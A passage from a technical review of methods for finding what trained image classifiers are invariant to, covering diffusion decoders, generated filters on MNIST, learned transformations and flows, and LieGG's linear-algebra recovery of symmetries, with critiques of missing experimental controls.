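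Rombach and colleagues applied the method to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and found that variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with layer depth. Pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that identifies people, but glasses persisted in samples from every layer. In a separate test, they changed one attribute of a face at a time and found that FaceNet's output was particularly sensitive to glasses and gender. The network may therefore fail to recognise someone who has just put on glasses.

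### Diffusion decoders

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a diffusion model to generate images guided by a network's representation, which is 2,048 numbers for the whole image. They keep the representation fixed and generate each sample from a new draw of random noise. They infer that the representation contains whatever all the samples share and leaves out whatever varies between them.

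Bordes and colleagues applied the rule mostly to networks trained without labels to produce similar outputs for differently altered copies of a photograph. The samples reproduced the object's size, the background's colours and whether the photograph was in black and white. This suggested that the networks' representations were not invariant to the alterations, although many researchers had believed they were. Samples from the last few layers, which users normally remove after training, varied much more.

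The rule can fail in both directions. In one, all samples may share a feature because the decoder always adds it. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a single-answer decoder that turned a grey Christmas hat red. If a sampling decoder did this every time, red would look like part of the representation. The paper's own model, RevFlow, first generates the activations of a deep layer, then those of a shallow layer, and finally the pixels. Since many images share the same deep activations, RevFlow samples the shallow ones instead of calculating a single answer. The shallow activations retain enough detail for an ordinary decoder to finish the picture. RevFlow is meant for producing images, but its design leaves less for the last decoder to fill in.

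The opposite error occurs when samples vary because they do not match the representation. Bordes and colleagues tested for this by encoding each sample again and ranking 50,000 validation photographs by their closeness to the new encoding. The original photograph came first almost every time for most of the networks trained without labels, but its average rank was 5.65 for the ordinary classifier. The check was therefore weakest where the aim is to extract a classifier's invariances.

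Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, measured the mismatch for 200 photographs and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Samples from Bordes and colleagues' decoder had an average squared distance of 277 from the target representation, compared with 71 for the nearest other photograph in the full datasets. An unrelated real photograph therefore usually matched the target better than the sample did, so differences between such samples are poor evidence of invariance.

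Shirahama and colleagues reduced the distance to 8.6 by returning to a search. They use Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, without further training, as a model of what pictures look like. At each step they estimate the finished image, compare its representation with the target and adjust the noise removal to reduce the difference. The target stays fixed and the initial noise varies. One image takes about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card, and raters found nothing recognisable from the original in 17% of cases. Matching the target closely still partly conflicts with producing a natural picture, as it did in 2014.

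*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) keeps more of the representation fixed. It uses the last grid of activations before the network averages over positions, which for ResNet-50 is 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. An added network feeds this grid into a frozen version of Stable Diffusion. Only the random seed varies between images generated from the same grid. The images also depend on what Stable Diffusion has learned and on a fixed text prompt for a high-quality, professional image.

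Neukirch and colleagues generated 10,000 images and checked whether the classifier's top prediction was the same for the new image as for the original.

| Classifier | Same first choice, full grid | Same first choice, averaged grid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

*Share of images generated by FeatInv that kept the original's predicted label.*

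The full grid is clearly better, but more than a third of the ResNet-50 images received a different label, so the network is not invariant to whatever changed in them. Anyone using FeatInv to study invariance would have to discard those images and then check how closely the activations of the rest match.

These decoders can also show what the network is sensitive to if the noise is fixed and the representation is changed. Neukirch and colleagues weaken one component of the activations, decode the original and weakened activations from the same seed, and look at which parts of the picture differ. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) reports that certain rotations of an encoder's features produce systematic colour shifts in the decoded image, which is a form of equivariance.

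In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) add the check that the 2017 search lacks. They shift a representation along one direction at a time, decode it, and give the resulting image to the actual classifier. An edit counts only if the classifier's decision changes and the intended component has moved. With this test, they found that a classifier for freight and passenger cars relied partly on a view down a receding railway track. A test for invariances would need the opposite criterion, that the image changes visibly while the classifier's output stays the same.

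## What the MNIST experiment showed

Kilcher and colleagues tested their method on one network and one dataset, MNIST. The network had five convolutional layers with ReLUs, max-pooling and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations to a standard mean and spread. They trained it for ten epochs (passes through the training images), then trained one generator for the filters of layer 4 and a separate one for those of layer 2. They submitted the paper to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but ICLR (2018) does not list it among that year's papers.

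### The altered digits

The main results are grids of digits, each with the original digit in the middle and the images that the search found for other latent codes around it. Layer 4 is one of the network's last layers, so Kilcher and colleagues expected complicated changes there, and they describe the results as "highly nonlinear and high-level transformations of the data". They predicted that an early layer would give simpler, more local changes. The layer 2 grids matched this prediction, showing changes in brightness and stroke width.

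The contrast between the layers is the most encouraging result in the paper, but depth alone might explain it. An activation in layer 4 depends on a larger area of the image than one in layer 2, and there are more nonlinear steps between it and the pixels. Almost any change to the layer 4 filters might therefore take a large, nonlinear change to the image to compensate. The paper doesn't test this. One could do so by altering the original filters at random, by about as much as the generator does, and running the same search. If the grids looked similar, the contrast would be due to depth and not to anything the generator had learned.

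The image prior makes the grids harder to interpret, particularly those for layer 2, because its penalties can alter brightness and the edges of strokes by themselves. The prior is the same for every image in a grid, so it cannot be the only cause of a steady change from one side to the other, but it influences which changes appear. The grids don't show the effect of the prior alone, because the middle image is the untouched original rather than the image the search would produce from the original code.

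### Two checks on the generator

Kilcher and colleagues also wanted to show that the generated filters still allow accurate classification, and that different codes produce different filters.

To test accuracy, Kilcher and colleagues used ten random codes to generate ten sets of filters for the layer. They applied each set to the previous layer's activations for each image, averaged the ten results, and retrained all the later layers on this average. Test accuracy was 0.982, against 0.971 for the original network, or 180 errors instead of 290 on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Chance in the selection of test images would rarely produce such a large gap. They had argued that averaging over transformations should not reduce accuracy if the transformations are irrelevant to the task, and they took the result as confirmation.

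Kilcher and colleagues examined the variety of the generated filters using multidimensional scaling, which plots each filter as a point on a plane so that the distances between points approximate the distances between filters. The generated versions of each original filter formed a wide cluster, so they concluded that the generator had not simply memorised the originals.

The plot rules out the trivial solution in which every code gives the same filters, but different filters can still have the same effect. For example, the filters (1, −1) and (2, −2) are separate points on such a plot, and the second always gives twice the response of the first. If batch normalisation follows and recalculates the mean and spread for each filter, it removes the factor of two and the activations are the same.

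### What an average of ten sets can show

Apply the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the pixels (5, 3). The responses are 5 and 3, and their average is 4. The mean of the two filters is (½, ½), and its response to the same pixels is also 4. The same holds for ten filters w₁ to w₁₀ and any input x, with ∗ for convolution:

(1/10) Σ (wᵢ ∗ x) = ((1/10) Σ wᵢ) ∗ x

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, prove this for any weighted sum of convolutions, provided that no normalisation or nonlinear function comes in between. (Batch normalisation with the same fixed statistics for all ten sets would make no difference, because it only rescales and shifts each channel.)

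If Kilcher and colleagues averaged before the ReLU, the layer they tested had a single set of filters, the mean of the ten, which the generator may never have produced. If the generated filters scatter evenly around the originals, as the clusters in the plot might suggest, the mean of ten independent sets is typically about a third as far from the originals as a single set is (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). The averaged layer could work well because it is close to the original, even if individual sets work badly.

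For example, suppose the original filter is (½, ½) and the network labels an image "bright" if the response exceeds 3.5. The images (5, 3) and (2, 6) both give 4, so both are bright. With the generated filter (1, 0), the responses are 5 and 2, so the network mislabels the second image. With (0, 1), they are 3 and 6, so it mislabels the first. The average of the two generated filters is the original filter, which labels both images correctly.

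If the averaging came after the ReLU, the ten sets would not reduce to one. For example, the filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1) respond to the image (5, 3) with 2 and −2, which the ReLU turns into 2 and 0, so the average is 1. The image (3, 5) also gives 1. The two filters therefore measure half the absolute difference between the pixels, which no single filter followed by a ReLU can do. The mean of the two filters is (0, 0), which gives zero for every image. With averaging after the ReLU, the tested layer would be equivalent to one with ten times as many filters, and the extra filters alone might explain some of the gain. The accuracy of a single set would still be unknown. In the example of the bright images, no response is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the average still hides the errors.

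The paper's notation fits either order. The formula for the average uses the name "Conv", which suggests a plain convolution, but the same notation represents the previous layer by its output after any nonlinear function. If the current layer's output is also taken after the nonlinear function, the discriminator could easily recognise generated activations that had not been through the ReLU, because some would be negative.

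A direct test would insert one generated set at a time into the fixed network, leave the later layers unchanged, and record the accuracy for each code. Ratzlaff and Fuxin did something similar with HyperGAN, evaluating its generated networks both singly and in groups without further training. Since the aim is to find what a particular network ignores, the test should also measure how often the network's predicted label stays the same, including on images it misclassifies.

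### Retraining and random filters

Retraining the later layers makes the accuracy figure even harder to interpret. If a generator replaces the filter (1, −1) with (−1, 1), the training losses can miss the error, and so can this test, because the retrained layers would learn the new signs.

The later layers may also have improved simply because they had more training. The original network's error rate of 2.9% is high for a convolutional network on MNIST. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) lists an error rate of 0.95% for LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, and rates between 2.83% and 5.0% for methods that just compare an image's raw pixels with stored examples. The original network had so much room to improve that retraining its later layers on the *original* layer 4 filters might also have raised accuracy to 0.982 or above. Kilcher and colleagues do not report this control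 or how long the retraining took.

Kilcher and colleagues also do not report a control with random filters, which work surprisingly well on MNIST. Ghiasi-Shirazi (2017), in *Generalizing the Convolution Operator in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with two convolutional layers, then trained it again with both layers' filters frozen at their random starting values. Accuracy averaged 99.14% with trained filters and 98.25% with random ones. Kilcher and colleagues' generated filters achieved about the same accuracy as the random ones. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, found an even smaller difference with a larger network. When they used only 300 labelled images, the network with random filters made fewer errors than the fully trained one (8.5% against 10.6%). *Image classification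 and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, a 2018 paper on networks with random weights, reports 99.4% accuracy on MNIST.

Random filters do much worse on harder images. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compares the best random and trained networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

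| Source | Images | Convolutional layers | Random filters | Trained filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | MNIST | 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Ghiasi-Shirazi | MNIST | 2 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% |

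*Test accuracy with random and with trained filters. The layers after the convolutions were trained in every case.*

These experiments are only approximate substitutes for the missing control, because they randomised all the convolutional layers, whereas a control for layer 4 would randomise only that layer and keep the first three as trained. The retrained layers should have an easier task in that control, so an accuracy of 0.982 with random filters would not be surprising.

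Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments also show how much later layers can compensate for random filters. On ImageNet, freezing random filters lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The loss was only 3 to 8 points in networks where the random filters are followed by a trained 1 × 1 convolution, which forms weighted sums of channels. Their result on weighted sums implies that such a layer can build useful filters from random ones, although normalisation and ReLUs between the two layers interfere with this.

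These results reveal a gap in Kilcher and colleagues' argument. Averaging over irrelevant transformations should not reduce accuracy, but transformations aren't necessarily irrelevant just because averaging over them leaves accuracy unchanged. On MNIST, a layer can lose or scramble much of its information and still leave enough for retrained layers to identify the digit. Colour photographs, which Kilcher and colleagues suggested for future work, would make the check more demanding.

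### The missing predictions

The paper does not report what the fixed network predicts for the images in the grids, although those predictions would be the most direct evidence. One could test this by running the search for many codes on several hundred test digits and giving each resulting image to the network with its original filters. The main result would be the share of images that keep their predicted label at each distance from the original code, along with the changes in the ten class scores. Bunne and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for their named transformations.

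The share of images that keep their label needs a baseline, because small changes seldom alter a label. The random filter changes suggested above for the grids would be a better baseline than random noise of the same size, since most directions in pixel space have little effect on the class scores. If images from generated filters kept their labels much more often than images from equally large random filter changes, the generator would have found something specific to the network. The result is hard to predict, because the search tends to move an image in directions to which the layer is sensitive. Someone would also have to look at the digits, since a network that still labels an image "3" after it has become an 8 is making a mistake.

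### How far the claims hold

Kilcher and colleagues conclude that they have "truly captured the invariances of the data" with regard to the classification task. They argue that the generator produces varied filters for each original one while retaining the network's accuracy. But they measured that accuracy using the average of ten generated filter sets, with the later layers retrained. The paper doesn't show that any single set preserves the network's accuracy, let alone its predictions. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the generator produces varied filters whose average retains enough information to classify most digits, and that changes in the code coincide with visible changes in the reconstructed images.

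They also describe the method as the first to extract a convolutional network's learned symmetries "in an explicit, parametrized manner". Parametrising a trained layer's filters for this purpose seems to have been new. Earlier measurements had started from a list of transformations, and feature inversion had produced equivalent images without parameters connecting them. However, only the family of filters is explicit. There is no formula for computing the altered image from an image and a code, so each image needs a new search.

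"Symmetries" is also a strong word, because a symmetry must be reversible. In the earlier example with the filter (cos z, sin z), the search without a prior took (3, 4) to about (2.62, 3.96) as z went from 0 to 0.1. Searching back from there to z = 0 changes only the first pixel and ends at (3, 3.96), so even in this simple example the search does not return exactly to its starting point. Kilcher and colleagues do not report whether their transformed digits return to the originals.

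Rombach and colleagues' later method comes closer to an explicit transformation of images because it needs no search once its networks are trained.

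## Learning image transformations that leave the output unchanged

Kilcher and colleagues learned a family of filters and then had to search for the matching images. Other methods learn the image transformation itself, applying it during training and penalising any change in the fixed network's output. This produces an explicit rule that needs no further search, and training includes the output check that the 2017 experiment lacked. However, researchers must choose what form the transformation may take, and the methods differ mainly in how much freedom they allow.

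### Affine changes of colour and position

Bunne and colleagues tested named transformations one at a time, and also trained a small network, the Invariant Transformer Net, to find its own. Its inputs are k₁ and k₂, two pairs of control numbers between 0 and 1. Two fully connected layers turn one pair into a 3 × 4 matrix that mixes each pixel's red, green and blue values and adds a constant to each. Two more layers turn the other pair into a 2 × 3 matrix that can shift, rotate, stretch or slant the image. The image goes through the colour change, then the spatial change, and then a fixed AlexNet. Since the matrices depend only on the control numbers, each setting of k₁ and k₂ gives the same transformation for every image.

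Training has to make the transformations large without spoiling AlexNet's predictions. To measure the size of a transformation with matrix A, Bunne and colleagues draw a set S of random vectors of length 1 and calculate how far A moves them:

L̂(A) = −(1/|S|) Σ ‖Ax − x‖²

Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss enlarges the transformation. Multiplying L̂(A) by each of the two control numbers in the pair and adding the results gives a loss L_k(A) that rewards large transformations most when the control numbers are large.

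It proved difficult to train with this loss and the classification loss together, because their values have very different ranges. Training therefore switches between them from batch to batch:

L = L_orig, if acc < acc_orig

L = c · L_k₁(A_colour) + L_k₂(A_space), otherwise

L_orig is AlexNet's classification loss, acc is its accuracy on the transformed batch, and acc_orig is a threshold based on its normal accuracy. If accuracy falls below the threshold, training adjusts the transformations to restore accuracy. Otherwise, training enlarges the transformations. Bunne and colleagues set the coefficient c by hand to strengthen the colour changes, because the network learned spatial changes much faster.

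On ImageNet photographs, the network learned to zoom out, rotate by no more than a few degrees, and shift colours weakly. It never zoomed in strongly. Bunne and colleagues suggest that zooming out only compresses the picture, whereas zooming in strongly would lose much of the information. AlexNet's loss stayed about the same on average as the transformations grew.

The loss may explain part of this preference. In this kind of spatial layer, the matrix maps each position in the new picture to the position in the old picture to copy from. Zooming out by a factor of two therefore doubles each position vector, and zooming in by two halves it. For a vector of length 1, the squared movement is (2 − 1)² = 1 when zooming out and (½ − 1)² = ¼ when zooming in. The reward for zooming out is thus four times as large, and even an extreme zoom in is never rewarded more than a twofold zoom out. A measure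 that treated the two equally would show how much of the preference comes from AlexNet.

The two numbers within a pair also enter the loss only through their sum, so the loss does not encourage them to have different effects. The 2017 method uses the network Q to encourage this. The switch tests average accuracy, which stays the same if one photograph in the batch becomes misclassified and another becomes correctly classified.

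The main limit is that the network can find only affine changes, so no setting of the control numbers thickens a stroke or changes a texture. Single units inside a classifier are invariant to more than affine changes. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found changes that altered the pixels more than affine ones did but preserved a unit's response better.

### Smooth warps

To go beyond affine changes, one can assign a velocity to every position in the picture and move the pixels accordingly for a time s. Equal velocities shift the picture, while a velocity of (−x₂, x₁) at each position (x₁, x₂) rotates it. Velocities that vary in other ways can bend it like a sheet of rubber. This assignment of velocities is called a *vector field*, and the motion it produces is its *flow*. If the field is smooth, reversing the velocities brings every point back, so the transformation has an inverse.

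An affine matrix need not have an inverse, since it can squash an image onto a line. *Deep Diffeomorphic Transformer Networks* (Detlefsen, Freifeld and Hauberg) found that affine layers can drift towards such transformations during training, after which the gradient gives almost no information about how to undo them. The paper used invertible warps instead, but trained them together with a classifier to improve the classifier's accuracy.

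Ko, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Infinitesimal Generators of Continuous Symmetries from Data*, trained warps against a fixed network. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with left–right flips as the only alteration of the photographs. A small network then produced ten vector fields on the image plane, whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. In each round of training, the pixels drifted along a field for a random time between −0.4 and 0.4. Ko and colleagues compared the ResNet's features for the warped and original photographs by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional. (The printed formula minimises this similarity, so a minus sign is presumably missing.)

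Two penalties prevent useless solutions. The first penalises fields that are not orthogonal, so ten copies of the same field would score badly. This penalty adjusts each field only to those before it in the list, and the changes that the network tolerates best tend to come first. The second penalises fields in which neighbouring points move very differently, such as one that moves a single border pixel across the picture.

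In all three runs, the first six fields were almost entirely affine, although the method did not require this. A plane has exactly six independent affine motions. The first two fields were shifts, and the third and fourth were close to rotation and scaling. The last four fields hardly moved the centre of the picture but moved its border a lot.

The ranking has several possible causes besides what the ResNet learned from data. Convolution, followed by averaging over positions, gives a network some tolerance to shifts by design. The smoothness penalty is also zero for a shift, because all points move equally, whereas in a rotation the outer points move faster. If all pixels counted equally, a rotation field of standard length would have a slope of about 1.22, above the penalty's threshold of 0.5. Running the same search on an untrained ResNet-18 would help separate these causes. A field can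 also rank first without leaving the features exactly the same.

Each field moves a given position the same way in every image, so it cannot thicken the strokes of a digit wherever they appear. That would require a transformation that depends on the image.

### Letting the transformation depend on the image

In *Oracle-Preserving Latent Flows*, Roman, Forestano and colleagues (2023) looked for transformations of MNIST images that preserve all ten of a classifier's outputs, φ(x), not only the predicted label. A neural network G, trained with four losses, takes an image x and returns a direction G(x) in which to change it. The new image is x + εG(x), where ε is a small number, and repeating the step traces a path through the space of images.

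The *invariance* loss measures how much the outputs change over m images:

L_inv = (1/mε²) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ + εG(xᵢ)) − φ(xᵢ)‖²

Suppose φ is the two-pixel filter (1, −1). Moving along (1, 1)/√2 adds the same amount to both pixels, which leaves the response unchanged, so the loss is zero. A step of size ε along (1, −1)/√2 changes the response by √2 ε, so the loss is (√2 ε)²/ε² = 2. Dividing by ε² keeps the loss from being small merely because the step is small.

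The *normalisation* loss excludes the trivial answer G(x) = 0 by pushing every direction towards length 1:

L_norm = (1/m) Σ (‖G(xᵢ)‖ − 1)² + (1/m) Σ (‖G(xᵢ)‖ − average length)²

To find several transformations at once, Roman and colleagues train several networks G₁, G₂ and so on. The *orthogonality* loss keeps their directions at right angles for each image:

L_ortho = (1/m) Σᵢ Σ (Gₐ(xᵢ) · G_b(xᵢ))², with the inner sum over all pairs a < b

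The *closure* loss tests whether the flows together form a group. Take a small step along the first flow and one along the second, then a step back along the first and one back along the second. If the order of steps matters, one does not return exactly to the start, and the leading part of the gap is the *Lie bracket* [Gₐ, G_b]. The loss is the total squared size of

[Gₐ, G_b] − Σ a_abc G_c, with the sum over c,

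where the constants a_abc are those that make it smallest. If it reaches zero, combining the flows produces no new ones. For example, small rotations about two axes in space leave a gap that is a rotation about the third axis, so two rotations are not closed but all three are.

Applying this method directly to pixels would mostly find trivial invariances. Some pixels near the corners are blank in every MNIST image, so a classifier may well ignore them. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much an image has changed, since a slight rotation alters many pixels. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far the ink must move to turn one image into the other, would be better but takes too long to compute at every training step.

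Roman and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder, look for flows among its short codes, and decode the results into images. They expect ordinary distance between codes to reflect meaningful differences between digits. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) gives similar reasons for working with codes, namely that transforming whole images takes a lot of computation, is harder to interpret, and is easily affected by irrelevant variation.

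### How many directions are left

The first case used only images of the digits zero and one, each encoded as two numbers, so every image was a point on a plane. The classifier's only output was the probability of one of the two digits, and the flow followed curves along which this probability was constant. Near the ones, moving along a curve rotated the digit anticlockwise. Near the zeros, it also stretched and enlarged the digit. Along the border between the two groups, the decoded images were confusing and remained so along the curve.

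When Roman and colleagues tried to learn two orthogonal flows on this plane, the loss stayed high. The plane has two dimensions and there is one constraint, so only one direction is free, and any direction at right angles to it changes the output. By the same count, MNIST's 784-pixel images have at least 774 free directions.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, prove more generally that a level set of a smooth function of d numbers with a single output has d − 1 dimensions, provided the gradient is not zero anywhere on it. A code of three numbers should therefore have two directions along which the output stays constant. Roman and colleagues found two orthogonal flows, both along the curved surfaces on which the probability of a zero was constant.

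Each further independent output removes another dimension from the level set. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) describes how to trace the set that remains. At each input, the method calculates the *null directions*, in which none of the outputs change to first order, and takes a small step along one of them. It recalculates the directions at each step because level sets are generally curved. A 2024 sequel, *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, extends the method to ReLU layers and explores higher-dimensional level sets by random walks.

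In the largest case, Roman and colleagues used all ten digits and a code of 16 numbers. They started from the centre of each digit's group of codes and followed one flow for 6,000 steps of 0.001 in each direction. They decoded images after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps, and the classifier gave the correct digit a probability of 1.0 for every image. They also report finding non-trivial orthogonal flows when they trained about ten at once.

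Ten class probabilities always add up to 1, so keeping nine of them fixed also fixes the tenth. Where these nine constraints on 16 numbers are independent, they leave seven dimensions, which can hold at most seven orthogonal directions. At least three of ten orthogonal flows must therefore change the probabilities.

### Saturated probabilities

A likely explanation is that the changes were too small to affect the loss much. Suppose the classifier gives "3" a score of 12 and each of the other nine digits a score of 0. The probability of a 3 is then 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹²), or about 0.99994. If the score falls to 10, the probability is still about 0.99959. Both probabilities round to 1.0, although the score has changed considerably.

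A direction that changes the score of 12 by one unit per unit of distance adds only about 3 billionths to the invariance loss, while violating orthogonality adds far more. Where the probabilities are this saturated, almost any direction in the 16-dimensional space counts as an invariance, so it is not surprising to find ten orthogonal flows. Using the class scores in the loss instead of the probabilities would restore ten constraints and leave six invariant directions.

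Roman and colleagues see the number of flows as a hint of non-Abelian symmetries, meaning that the order in which they are applied matters. The number alone is weak evidence, because shifts along ten different axes give the same result in any order. Roman and colleagues report no closure test for these flows.

Saturation also weakens the evidence from the 6,000 steps. The paths began at the centres of the groups, where a classifier is usually most certain, so the probability might have stayed at 1.0 in many other directions too. Moving the same distance in random directions would provide a baseline. The path along the border between zeros and ones was a harder test because probabilities there respond to small changes. The two probabilities stayed comparable along this path but fluctuated somewhat, which Roman and colleagues attribute to the small number of images in that region.

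Large photograph classifiers have wide regions of high confidence too. Balasubramanian and colleagues explored them with an algorithm that starts from one photograph and moves towards another, for example from a goose to a Scottish terrier. At each step, it takes the difference between the current image and the target and removes the component along the gradient of the classification loss. It takes a short step in the remaining direction, then makes a small correction to raise the confidence again. It stops if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

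A standard ResNet-50 classified every image as a goose with high confidence along a path from a goose to an image that people would see as a terrier. Confidence was also high along the straight line between these two images, but dropped rapidly just beyond the end of the line. Each path is a one-parameter transformation that preserves the output as required, so checking the output alone cannot exclude transformations that turn a goose into a dog. In the method of Roman and colleagues, only the autoencoder works against such transformations, because it generates images that resemble its training data.

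### Whose invariances, and which ones

On MNIST, Roman and colleagues train a new classifier, with three hidden layers, to predict the digit from the autoencoder's code. The losses preserve this classifier's outputs, so the flows are not invariances of an existing image classifier. A convolutional network trained on the original images could react differently to the decoded ones. To extract the invariances of a fixed network φ, one could instead leave out the new classifier, apply φ to the decoded image, and preserve φ(D(z)), where D is the decoder and z is the code. The losses would work as before, and the flows would be invariances of φ, limited to images that the decoder can produce.

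Even then, the flows would not be unique. If seven directions are free at every point, a flow can follow any of them and turn from one to another along the way, so a second training run may find quite different transformations. Shaw, Kunapuli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields* that the ambiguity exists even with one free direction. Multiplying a vector field by any function changes the speed of the flow from place to place but not its path, so the output stays the same. Roman and colleagues' normalisation fixes the speed, but not the choice among several directions.

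Shaw and colleagues demonstrated their method on a small network trained to compute x² + y² from points in a disc. Apart from very small terms, the vector field they recovered was (−0.7075y, 0.7067x), which is almost exactly a rotation. However, they searched only affine fields, and a field that turns the outer points faster than the inner ones would preserve x² + y² equally well. The network determines the level sets, which here are circles, but the choice of which fields to search partly determines which motion along them is recovered.

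Shaw and colleagues also consider whether a network's invariance carries over to the true function it approximates. If the two differ by at most ε for every input, moving along a level set of the network changes the true function's value by at most 2ε, because the error is at most ε at each end. Image classifiers do not meet this condition, as the goose that turned into a terrier shows.

Some of the most recent work on learned nonlinear transformations changes a network's weights instead of its input. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) learns weight changes that preserve the outputs of small networks and of parts of larger ones, including the Pythia language models. A known example of such a change is doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it. These changes keep the output for each image the same, so they do not show which changes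 to an image the network ignores. No method published by late 2026 appears to have learned nonlinear, image-dependent transformations directly against the output of a large existing photograph classifier, although the required fixed network and decoder are both widely available.

Restricting the candidate transformations, as Shaw and colleagues did, makes the results easier to interpret and the search much simpler. LieGG (2022) considers only linear transformations and can find them without training another network.

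## Recovering symmetries by linear algebra

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, turn the requirement that the output stay the same into linear equations and solve them.

### Small steps and the exponential map

A *Lie group* is a group whose members vary smoothly, such as the rotations of the plane. Any large rotation is made up of many tiny ones, and a tiny rotation by t radians moves the point (x₁, x₂) by about t(−x₂, x₁). In matrix form, it moves x to about x + thx, where h, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), is the *infinitesimal generator* of the rotations.

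Taking n steps of size t/n multiplies x by (I + th/n)ⁿ, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. As n grows, the product approaches the *matrix exponential*:

exp(th) = I + th + (th)²/2 + (th)³/6 + …

For rotations, h² = −I, so the even terms of the exponential series add up to cos t times I and the odd terms to sin t times h. The result has rows (cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t), which is a rotation by t. Setting h = I instead gives a scaling by a factor of eᵗ. The few fixed numbers in h therefore determine the transformation for every value of t.

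### One equation for each data point

Let F be one output of the fixed network and x an input of n numbers. The family exp(th) preserves the output at x if F(exp(th)x) does not depend on t. Setting its rate of change at t = 0 to zero gives

Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ) hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0, with the sum over all i and j.

Here hx is the direction in which the input starts to move, and the derivatives measure how the network's output responds to movement in each coordinate. For a trained network, x and the derivatives are known. The only unknowns are the n² entries of h, and each is multiplied by a known number, so every data point gives one linear equation.

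The two-pixel filter (1, −1) has derivatives 1 and −1 everywhere, so its equation is (h₁₁ − h₂₁)x₁ + (h₁₂ − h₂₂)x₂ = 0. This holds for every image only if the two rows of h are equal. If both rows are (1, 0), for example, the exponential of th adds (eᵗ − 1)x₁ to both pixels, which leaves their difference unchanged. The method cannot find the symmetry "add t to both pixels", because multiplying by a matrix cannot change the image (0, 0).

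The equation at one data point covers only the start of the path along which a transformation moves that point. For a large transformation to preserve the output, the equation must hold all along the path, so the data must include enough different inputs. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (Otto, Zolman and colleagues, 2023) proves in a more general setting that a finite random sample almost surely gives the right set of solutions, but the proof does not give the sample size needed.

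### Working through the circle

Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and F = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The derivatives are 2x₁ and 2x₂, so the equation is

2x₁²h₁₁ + 2x₁x₂(h₁₂ + h₂₁) + 2x₂²h₂₂ = 0.

Three points are enough:

- (1, 0) gives 2h₁₁ = 0.
- (0, 1) gives 2h₂₂ = 0.
- (0.707, 0.707) gives h₁₁ + h₁₂ + h₂₁ + h₂₂ = 0, and therefore h₁₂ = −h₂₁.

Up to a constant factor, the only solution is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), whose exponential is a rotation. Three equations in four unknowns always have a solution, so a fourth point is a useful check. The matrix also satisfies the equation given by the point (0.6, 0.8).

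This method finds rotation without being given it as a candidate. For the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 1, the same steps give h₁₂ = −4h₂₁, a motion around the ellipse that a list of named transformations would probably not include.

Real networks rarely satisfy all the equations exactly. Moskalev and colleagues stack the equations into a *polarization matrix* E, with one row per data point and one column per unknown, and apply *singular value decomposition*. This produces candidates for h that, when each is written as a single list of numbers, are perpendicular and have length 1. Each candidate has a singular value, the length of the vector obtained by multiplying E by the candidate. A value of zero means the candidate satisfies every equation, and a small value means it nearly does.

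For the three points on the circle, the singular values are 2.61, 2, 1.08 and 0, and the 0 corresponds to rotation. The number of singular values near zero is the number of independent symmetries. No other matrix of length 1 gives a smaller average squared change in F over the data than the candidate corresponding to the smallest singular value.

### Symmetry variance and symmetry bias

Moskalev and colleagues define two measures. One of them, *symmetry variance*, is the square of the smallest singular value, divided by the number of data points. It is the average squared rate at which the output changes along the network's most invariant direction, so zero means perfect invariance for small steps.

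*Symmetry bias* is the distance between a recovered matrix and the nearest infinitesimal generator of the true symmetry, so measuring it requires knowing that symmetry. Suppose the recovered matrix has rows (0.1, −0.7) and (0.7, 0.1). The nearest infinitesimal generator of rotations has rows (0, −0.7) and (0.7, 0), so the bias is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. By the time the recovered transformation has turned an image through a full circle, the accumulated error has enlarged the image about 2.5 times.

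The variance in one direction also needs to be compared with the variance in others, because a network that hardly responds to anything has low variance in every direction. A gap between the smallest singular value and the others is better evidence of a specific invariance than a small value alone.

### Tests with a known answer

The first test used a formula for two vectors of five numbers each:

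f(x₁, x₂) = sin‖x₁‖ − ½‖x₂‖³ + (x₁ · x₂)/(‖x₁‖‖x₂‖)

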